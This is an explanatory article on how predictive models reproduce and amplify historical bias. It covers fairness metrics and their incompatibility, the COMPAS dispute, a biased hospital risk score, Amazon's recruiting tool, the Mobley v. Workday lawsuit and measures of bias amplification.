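# How predictive models amplify historical bias, and whether goal-directed agents reduce or worsen it

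## What historical bias is and how unfairness is measured

A predictive model is a statistical rule that estimates something unknown about a case from recorded facts. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, employers whether a candidate will do well, and courts whether a defendant will reoffend. The models are fitted to records of past cases from institutions that have not always treated people fairly. They can reproduce that unfairness, and in some conditions they widen the gap between groups beyond what the records show.

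### How a model learns from past cases

An employer might have records on several thousand people it once hired. Each record contains features, which are facts from the application such as years of experience and test results. It also contains a label, which is the outcome the model will have to predict, such as whether the person did well in the first year. Fitting the model means adjusting the numbers inside it until its estimates are as close as possible to the labels, on average over all the cases. Developers usually keep some records out of the fitting and check the finished model against them, because without these test data they could not tell whether it works on new people. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) includes this check in its outline of the process.

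The fitted model uses a new applicant's features to produce a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that reads as a probability. Somebody then has to turn the score into a decision, commonly by setting a threshold, such as interviewing everyone who scores above 0.6. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. A lower threshold selects more of the people who would do well but also more who would not, and the data do not determine where to set it.

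A predictor produces an estimate but does not choose an action. A goal-directed agent chooses actions for their expected effect on an objective, often over many steps, and those actions can change the people and records it encounters later.

### Historical bias and what a model can do with it

Historical bias is unfairness in past decisions or conditions that the data record. Suresh and Guttag define it as a mismatch between the world as it is and the values a model ought to express, which remains even when sampling and measurement are perfect. In their example, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate. Google nonetheless changed its results to show a higher share of women. Whether that was right is a question about values, so two people can disagree about whether the same data contain historical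 bias.

A model can reproduce, amplify or reduce such a bias. Suppose that managers used to offer jobs to 40% of men and 30% of women with equally good qualifications, a gap of ten percentage points. A model that recommends 40% of such men and 30% of such women reproduces the gap. One that recommends 45% and 25% doubles it. This is bias amplification, which means that the disparity in the outputs is larger than the one in the training data. A model that recommends 37% and 33% reduces the gap. This example has only one gap, but real models have several, and the same model can narrow one while widening another. Anyone who wants to measure amplification exactly must therefore first choose which disparity to count.

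### The main measures, on one table

The counts below are invented. Two groups of 1,000 people apply for a job, and a model recommends some of them. The employer hires everyone, which is unrealistic, so that it can learn how each person performs in the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did well, and the model recommended them (true positives) | 350 | 210 |
| Did well, but the model passed them over (false negatives) | 150 | 90 |
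| Did badly, but the model recommended them (false positives) | 150 | 90 |
| Did badly, and the model passed them over (true negatives) | 350 | 610 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. Here 500 of the 1,000 people in group A did well, and 300 of the 1,000 in group B, so the base rates are 50% and 30%.

The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model picks out. It is 70% in both groups (350 out of 500 in group A and 210 out of 300 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome whom the model picks out. It is 30% in group A (150 out of 500) and about 13% in group B (90 out of 700).

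Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. This model fails it because it recommends 50% of group A and 30% of group B. It would also fail the "80 percent rule" of American discrimination law, which requires the acceptance rate for any group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group (Pessach and Shmueli, 2020). Here the ratio is 60%. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. They add that when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a model that predicts every outcome correctly.

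Their alternative, equalised odds, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. A perfect model always meets this requirement. The model in the table fails because its false positive rates differ (30% and 13%). It does meet a weaker condition they call equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, because a person who would do well has a 70% chance of being recommended in either group.

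A model is calibrated if a given score means the same chance of the outcome in every group, so that a score of 70% always means a 70% chance. The table has only two scores, "recommended" and "not recommended". Among the recommended, 70% did well in each group. This share is the positive predictive value, and predictive parity means that it is equal across groups. But among those not recommended, 30% did well in group A (150 of 500) and only about 13% in group B (90 of 700), so the model is not calibrated. Conversely, Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a well-calibrated score can have unequal positive predictive values at a given threshold, because among people above the threshold, one group may have higher scores than the other.

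A vendor could therefore call this model fair, a critic could call it unfair, and both would have correct arithmetic.

### The COMPAS dispute

Much the same argument began in 2016 over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk score from the company Northpointe. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and the software scores their risk of committing a new offence (recidivism) from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

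The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 whom officials had assessed before trial. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters matched these scores to court and jail records, defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, and treated every score above "low" as a prediction of recidivism. The "positive" outcome is now a bad one, so a false positive is a person who scored above "low" but whom the police did not arrest again.

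| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Positive predictive value | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

ProPublica concluded from the upper two rows that the errors hurt Black defendants and favoured white ones. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion based on the bottom row, where a raised score meant about the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. In its reply, ProPublica accepted that about 60% of the people rated higher risk in both groups went on to commit new crimes, but said the disparity lay in the other 40%, who did not.

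Chouldechova reanalysed the data and found support for both accounts. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or higher. Its error rates differed between Black and white defendants across the whole range of cut-offs, including the stricter cut-off of 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

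ProPublica's data contained a mistake, but correcting it does not overturn the central finding. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had *not* been rearrested, which left 998 too many recidivists in the data. Removing them lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the positive predictive values. The false positive rate stays the same because it counts only people without a new arrest, and the false negative rate barely changes.

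*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates that the average Black defendant's COMPAS score is 12% to 19% higher than that of other defendants with the same criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. This estimate compares scores between similar people rather than error rates, so it addresses a different question from the one that divided ProPublica and Northpointe. It also depends on the choice of controls, because any relevant difference they omit will show up as an effect of race.

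### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the pattern in the COMPAS figures follows from a short piece of algebra, so it is not specific to that software. Below, N is the number of people in a group, p is its base rate, TPR is the true positive rate, FPR is the false positive rate and PPV is the positive predictive value.

1. The group contains N × p people with the outcome, and the model picks out a share TPR of them. So the number of true positives is N × p × TPR.
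2. PPV is the share of true positives among everyone the model picks out. For each true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, and the number of false positives is N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The group contains N × (1 − p) people without the outcome. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

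If PPV and TPR are 0.7 in both groups and only the base rate differs, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.43 × 0.7, or 30%, at a base rate of 50%, and 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.7, or about 13%, at a base rate of 30%. These are the rates in the invented table, and a better model could not have avoided the difference while keeping PPV and TPR equal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) computes the error rates of a calibrated score at every possible threshold for the same two base rates, and finds no threshold that closes the gap.

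The same gap is unfair in different ways depending on the setting. In the hiring example, group A's 30% are people who got a recommendation they did not merit. If the score decides who stays in jail, the 30% are people who are held although they would not have committed a crime. Chouldechova calculates the effect of a simple sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the maximum penalty minus the minimum, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the maximum is twelve months longer than the minimum, ProPublica's rates would add an average of about two and a half months for Black defendants who do not reoffend.

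ProPublica's counts also allow a rough estimate of how much the base rates matter in the real case. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If white defendants had kept their base rate but had the PPV and TPR of Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%. The actual rates were 23% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants, so the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap. The rest comes from the score catching a smaller share of white recidivists (52%) than of Black recidivists (72%).

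Equalising some of these quantities can make others worse. Chouldechova calculates that lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants, while keeping PPV equal, would raise Black defendants' false negative rate to around 70%, so the score would miss most of those who reoffend. She thinks it is better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ between the groups, for example by setting a separate threshold for each, and shows that even small differences in PPV allow a wide range of error rates.

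Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no classifications. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for scores. They showed that a score can meet three conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. The last two are a version of equalised odds for scores.

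Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a proof that needs little more than averages. Let x be the average score among people with the outcome and y the average among people without it, each the same in both groups. Calibration forces a group's overall average score to equal its base rate. With base rates of 50% and 30%, this means:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3

Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives 0.2x − 0.2y = 0.2, so x is 1 more than y. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, x must be 1 and y must be 0, which means the score predicts everyone perfectly.

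Equal base rates guarantee that some score meets all three conditions, but the example that Kleinberg and colleagues offer gives everybody the same number, which would be of no use to a court. They also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a judge who estimates risk from experience as much as to software.

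Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds when base rates differ. If a model satisfies equalised odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and the model picks a share p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR of each group, where p is that group's base rate. Demographic parity requires these shares to match, but with different base rates they match only when TPR equals FPR. The model then picks people with and without the outcome equally often, so its picks carry no information about the outcome. Smola and Smola extend this result to any pair of demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration, in versions that cover the whole range of a score. They also trace the problem back to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests found that their definitions of fairness could not all hold together.

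Their own new theorem is broader. It shows that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify a model as fair, because if the data of two groups differ in any way, some further comparison will reveal a difference. But that comparison may be one that nobody has reason to care about. Their practical advice, to choose criteria that suit the setting, is more useful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests, for example, equal false positive rates for detention, equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician will interpret.

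### What the measures take for granted

Equalised odds, calibration and predictive parity all compare a model's output with the label, so they treat the label as correct. Pessach and Shmueli point out that equalised odds assumes the base rates are representative and free of bias. Demographic parity doesn't need this assumption because it doesn't use the label. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes this as a practical advantage when reliable labels are hard to get.

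The assumption is doubtful in the COMPAS data. The label is rearrest, while courts care about reoffending, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people the data count as law-abiding must have offended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, both ProPublica's and Northpointe's rates are wrong, and a base rate inflated by heavier policing has the same effect in the identity as a real difference in conduct.

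## How past unfairness enters a predictive model

Most data about people have faults, as the rearrest records do, but the faults arise in different ways, and a repair for one can be useless against another. The people who made the record may have judged unfairly (label bias). The developer may pick a target that measures the wrong thing. Outcomes may be missing for everyone an institution turned away (selective labels), or the data may include very few members of some group. A developer who deletes a protected attribute may leave in other features that reveal it.

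### Biased labels

Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each include 500 qualified people. Past recruiters rejected everyone who was unqualified, but they accepted 80% of the qualified people in group A and only 60% in group B. That made 400 acceptances in group A and 300 in group B. If a developer trains a model on these records to predict who was accepted, and it predicts every record correctly, it will recommend 40% of group A and 30% of group B, although the groups are equally qualified.

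Testing the model on held-back records will not expose the problem, because the same recruiters made the decisions in those records. The table compares this model with one that recommends every qualified person and nobody else. Each cell lists group A first, then group B.

| | Model that matches the records | Model that finds the qualified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share recommended | 40%, 30% | 50%, 50% |
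| Accuracy, judged by the records | 100%, 100% | 90%, 80% |
| False positive rate, judged by the records | 0%, 0% | 17%, 29% |
| Accuracy, judged by real qualification | 90%, 80% | 100%, 100% |
| True positive rate, judged by real qualification | 80%, 60% | 100%, 100% |

Measured against the records, the biased model is perfectly accurate and satisfies equalised odds and calibration. The fair model looks less accurate and seems to favour group B, because it recommends 200 people in that group whom the recruiters wrongly turned down. Demographic parity would flag the biased model, but it would flag the same recommendations even if group B really had fewer qualified people.

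The example assumes that the features reveal which qualified people the recruiters rejected. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses a case where they do not, because a biased labeller marks a random share of one group's qualified people as unqualified. If that share is small, the most accurate yes-or-no model still recommends all the qualified people in the group, and the bias disappears from its output. If more than half are mislabelled, it recommends none of them.

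Researchers can seldom check a model against both biased and unbiased labels. *ABCFair* (2024) does so with a dataset on school performance that has both. Its experiments trained several fairness methods on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels, the trade-off most studies report, but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones. The methods that did better on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This result comes from only one dataset, but it matches the arithmetic above. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers on fairness often admit that their labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

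### A target that measures the wrong thing

The labels in a dataset can all be correct and still be the wrong thing to predict. In the United States, for example, many hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and outcomes of one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

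The algorithm did not use race as an input. Yet at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on places in the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

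The gap arose because the algorithm used a patient's predicted total medical costs in the coming year as a proxy for need. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, job and childcare demands, discrimination and distrust of the health system. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will rank Black patients below equally sick white patients.

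The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was better than the total-cost model at finding sick patients but somewhat worse at finding expensive ones. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

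The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its national data and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors at the hospital corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each score band would have made it 26.9%.

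The 84% comes from scores calculated on past data, so it does not measure how many patients later got better care. The new target may also keep some of the old bias, because a count of chronic conditions depends on diagnosis. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the count will understate their needs too.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

The invented employer in the first section hired everyone, so it could check every prediction. A real employer learns how people perform only if it hires them. Likewise, a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a test on past loans therefore measures a model's errors only among people the bank approved. Bail has the same problem, because a court can see whether a released defendant is rearrested but not what a detained one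 would have done. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds child welfare, where agencies record some outcomes, such as a placement in foster care, only for families they chose to investigate.

Selective labels can mislead even when every recorded outcome is true. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example, restated here in terms of loans. Every applicant would repay, but 90% of them have one value of some feature and 10% have the other. If a lender's model accepts only the 10%, the lender will see only repaid loans and can retrain on them forever without learning that the other 90% would also have repaid.

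Statisticians have standard corrections for unrepresentative samples, many of which give extra weight to accepted people who resemble the refused. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even if the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. One reason is that if judges never release a certain kind of defendant, there is nobody to give the extra weight to. The paper's own method fills in some of the missing outcomes by assuming that when several experts consistently reject a type of case, the outcome would have been bad. That seems reasonable for a medical diagnosis, but if the experts share a prejudice, the method records their prejudiced judgments as outcomes.

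Researchers can also learn about detained defendants by comparing judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how researchers on bail have used the fact that some courts assign cases to strict and lenient judges almost at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, and police rearrest 90 of those released. A lenient judge with a similar caseload releases 800, and police rearrest 150. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would have, the extra 200 people account for 60 rearrests, a rate of 30%. Researchers can use that rate to estimate how often police would have rearrested some of the people the strict judge detained, had they been released.

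We still don't know how many of the 200 people whom even the lenient judge keeps in jail would have been rearrested if released. It could be anywhere from none to all of them, so the rearrest rate for the whole caseload could be as low as 15% or as high as 35%. Narrowing that range requires either making an assumption or releasing some of them and seeing what happens.

### Thin data, and proxies for a deleted attribute

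People often blame unfair models on a shortage of data about minority groups. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this by deliberately damaging training data. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group, and in others they kept everyone but changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They always tested the models on undamaged data. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the groups, in percentage points. The last column measures how well the other features reveal group membership, from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect).

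| Prediction and groups | Original data | Group absent from training | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled | Proxy strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, by gender | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Income, by marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Rearrest (COMPAS data), by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Local crime rate, by race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
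| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| Credit risk, by age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Chest disease, by gender | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Skin disease, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Removing a group completely made results worse by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight comparisons. Label bias did much more damage, especially where proxies were strong. When proxies identify who belongs to the group, a model can learn to lower its estimates for that group alone. Otherwise, the false labels lower its estimates for everyone, so both groups lose but the gap between them stays small.

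With 20% of the labels changed, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons when the group was missing, though most of these differences were within the normal variation between runs. Collecting more data on a group may therefore not help if the labels are bad.

Thin data can still matter. A model trained on one group will work for another only if the features relate to the outcome in roughly the same way in both, which seems to have been true of most of these datasets. Obermeyer and colleagues mention facial recognition, which performs worse on women and Black people, as a known failure. The experiment also used the original datasets, including COMPAS, as its "undamaged" data, with whatever bias they already had.

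Deleting a protected attribute often fails to remove bias because proxies for it remain in the data. A name on a CV can reveal gender, and so can a combination of features that look harmless individually. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most closely related to the protected attribute, one after another, label bias did less harm.

Amazon ran into this problem with an experimental recruiting tool. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Reuters, 2018), Dastin reported, citing five people familiar with the project, that a team had been building programs since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men (*Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, Recruiter, 2018). The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's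 colleges, and it favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" (Reuters report, extracted on the blog Super Punch, 2018).

Amazon made the programs neutral to the offending terms but could not be sure that other terms would not have the same effect. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that the company had given up the tool by early 2017. Bias may not have been the only reason, since Arab News (2018) adds that the technology was returning results almost at random. Amazon's data are not public, so the account rests on what the sources told Reuters.

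### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may make more evidence public. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. By his account, he sent over 100 applications to employers that screened candidates with Workday's software, and every one failed, sometimes within hours.

BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so that it learns to favor people like those already hired. They also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have indicated his race. Workday disputes the claim about training and says its tools assess only qualifications.

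The court has so far ruled on which claims can go ahead. On 12 July 2024 it held that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. It dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed a claim of disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others. Law and the Workplace (2024) quotes the court's reasoning that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation of biased training data, "support a plausible inference" that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. That was enough for the lawsuit to continue, but the court was assessing allegations and had not examined the software.

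In May 2025 the court hearing the Workday case gave preliminary approval for older applicants to pursue an age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

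The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to sue as a class. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age group too. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. In the filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. If so, the allegation about learning from existing workforces could be true of only some of the features.

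Workday also notes that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This argument seems weaker, because most applications fail at any employer. The plaintiffs count more than 356 million applications through Workday's software in 2024 and more than 27 million offers. A better test would compare how often applicants from each group advance at similar employers with and without the feature. No court has yet found that Workday's tools learned from biased hiring, or that they rejected anyone because of a protected attribute.

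### Could the data reflect real differences?

A gap in the records does not prove that the records are biased. If group B in the hiring example had only 300 qualified people and the recruiters had accepted all of them, the acceptance rate would be the same 30%. Telling bias from a real difference between groups requires a second measurement that does not depend on the people suspected of bias. The health-care study used blood tests, which showed that Black patients were sicker, so better health could not explain their lower costs.

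Unfairness is harder to identify in crime data, because racial gaps in rearrest could come from differences in involvement in crime or in law enforcement. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) finds limited evidence that enforcement is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. For lower-level offences, which make up most arrests, it gives reason to think that an offender's chance of arrest varies by race.

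Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined the violent crimes more closely in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They used police records of about 3.5 million incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, and checked which ones led to an arrest. For murder and rape, Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates within the same state. For robbery and assault, white offenders generally had the higher rate, the reverse of what critics of arrest data usually fear. Much of this difference arose because police forces that dealt with larger shares of Black offenders made arrests less often.

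The researchers suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less. In either case, the records would understate violent offending by Black people relative to white people, and unfair policing might still be the cause. However, the estimates leave out unreported crimes, and the apparent effect of race changed in size and even direction with the sample of crimes.

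*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that no evidence supports the presumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, because reliable data exist only on arrests. This claim is too strong for violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which descriptions of offenders, given by victims rather than police, roughly match the racial make-up of arrests. The argument is more persuasive for drug and traffic offences, which police detect largely by looking for them.

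Surveys can also help correct arrest records. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses surveys of drug use and of crime victims to estimate how often an offence leads to arrest in each group, then divides the number of arrests by that rate. If two groups each have 100 arrests, but police make an arrest for 10% of the first group's offences and 20% of the second's, the first group committed about 1,000 offences and the second about 500. A model trained on the arrests alone would treat the two groups as if they had committed the same number of offences.

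## When a model exaggerates the bias in its data

The model trained on the biased recruiters' records reproduced their 10-point gap exactly. Other models produce a wider gap than the one in their training data. This can happen in a single round of training, even when every label is correct.

### How a cut-off widens a gap

Suppose 60% of the people in group A and 40% of those in group B did well in a job, and the application forms reveal nothing useful except which group a person belongs to. The best a model can do is give everyone in group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B 0.4. These scores are calibrated, and they differ by the same 20 points as the outcomes. But if the employer accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, it will accept all of group A and nobody from group B, so a 20-point gap in outcomes becomes a 100-point gap in acceptance rates.

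An employer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to change this rule, which classifies 60% of the applicants correctly. Accepting a random 60% of group A and a random 40% of group B would preserve the original gap but classify only 52% correctly.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) give a more extreme example in *Mind the Gap*. Managers used to hire 51% of men and 49% of women, and a model with a cut-off at 50% hires every man and no women. The managers' decisions account for 2 points of the resulting 100-point gap, and the cut-off accounts for the other 98. To separate the two parts, Plecko and Bareinboim subtract each person's score from the final decision (1 for yes, 0 for no) and call the result the margin complement. In the 60/40 example, the margin complement is +0.4 for everyone in group A and −0.4 for everyone in group B, so the cut-off adds 80 points to the original 20.

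A cut-off can also narrow a gap. If the success rates were 90% and 60%, everyone in both groups would score above 0.5 and the employer would accept them all.

The effect is weaker when the features are more informative about each person. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018), Leino, Black and colleagues derived a formula for how often the most accurate possible classifier predicts the more common outcome. The formula assumes that the features follow bell curves, and its result depends on how far apart the curves are for people who succeed and people who fail. The table applies it to the two groups above, for a model that is given each person's group.

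| Distance between the curves, in standard deviations | Group A accepted | Group B accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (features are useless) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| Actual success rates | 60% | 40% |

Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable, because any other yes-or-no rule would make more mistakes. They also found an avoidable kind. When training data are scarce, gradient descent, a common training method, gives too much weight to features that are only slightly informative. If most of these weak features point towards the same outcome, the model predicts that outcome too often, even if the two outcomes are equally common in the data. Adding data or removing the overweighted features reduces the problem. In a network that labelled photographs of celebrities as "attractive" or not, removing these features eliminated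 95% of the excess without making the network less accurate.

### Measuring what the model added

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) made amplification widely known with a result from image labelling. The study used about 60,000 photographs from imSitu, a collection that records the activity in each picture and who is doing it. Men were doing the cooking in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in 16% of the trained model's predictions for new images.

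This measure of amplification takes the gender that accounts for more than half of an activity's training images and calculates how much its share grows in the model's predictions. For cooking, women's share rose from 67% to 84%, an increase of 17 percentage points. The average increase was 5.0 points across all 212 activities and 3.6 points for objects in MS-COCO, another image collection. Activities that were already lopsided tended to become more so, but only 46% of all activities showed any amplification.

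*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) identifies several faults in this measure. One is that two models can make the same number of mistakes that exaggerate a pattern, yet get different scores. Suppose two groups appear in 50 images each, and an activity is present in 40 of the first group's images and 10 of the second's. A model that misses the activity in all ten of the second group's images scores 0.2, while a model that wrongly detects it in the first group's other ten images scores 0.033.

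The measure can also associate an object with the wrong group when one group appears more often in the data. MS-COCO has about 2.5 times as many images of men as of women, so men appear in 56% of the images with ovens even though images of women are more likely to include one. The measure therefore counts ovens as associated with men. When the model linked ovens more strongly with women, the measure recorded a reduction in bias instead of an increase.

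This measure of amplification also does not distinguish between predicting the object from the person and predicting the person from the object. In one example, men's share of the images with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model predicted too few keyboards in images of men, so the amplification came from predicting men too often in images with keyboards.

Their replacement calculates the two directions separately. For decisions about people, the relevant direction is from the protected attribute A to the task T:

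BiasAmp = average of s × [P(predicted T = 1, given group a) − P(actual T = 1, given group a)]

The average covers every combination of a group and a task. The sign s is +1 if the group and the positive outcome occur together more often than they would by chance, and −1 otherwise. In the 60/40 example, group A's rate rises by 0.4 and group B's falls by 0.4. Both changes reinforce the existing pattern, so BiasAmp is 0.4. With two groups and one task, BiasAmp is always half the growth in the gap between the groups' rates.

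Wang and Russakovsky tested the measures by hiding the people in the images. Zhao's measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which would suggest that hiding them made the bias worse. The new measure showed that people's appearance had less influence on which objects the model predicted, while the objects had more influence on which gender it predicted.

They also reanalysed the original MS-COCO predictions. The model had labelled 75.6% of the images as showing men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Moving the cut-off to correct this reduced the amplification on Zhao's measure from 0.040 to 0.001, so most of the amplification originally found for MS-COCO came from the default cut-off.

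The directional measure could also give a score of zero to a model that creates a gap where none existed. If the training data contain no gap, s is the same for both groups, and a rise for one cancels an equal fall for the other. *DPA* (2024) proposes a measure for both balanced and unbalanced data, based on how well one can predict the task and the protected attribute from each other.

Networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training can also have quite different values of BiasAmp, even when they are almost equally accurate. Wang and Russakovsky recommend reporting the range of values over several runs. They found that 25 of 48 recent papers on fairness gave no error bars.

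### Experiments with artificial groups

It's hard to find the causes of amplification in photographs of people because the groups differ in so many ways. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues created artificial groups instead in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022). They randomly divided the categories in standard image collections into "positive" and "negative" and trained networks to tell the two apart. An image's group depended only on whether the researchers had inverted it. In one setting they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, which made inversion a useful but imperfect clue to the label.

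The networks consistently amplified the bias in the data when it was at intermediate levels, usually more as it grew stronger. They did not amplify bias when the data had none, or when the bias was already at its maximum and could not increase.

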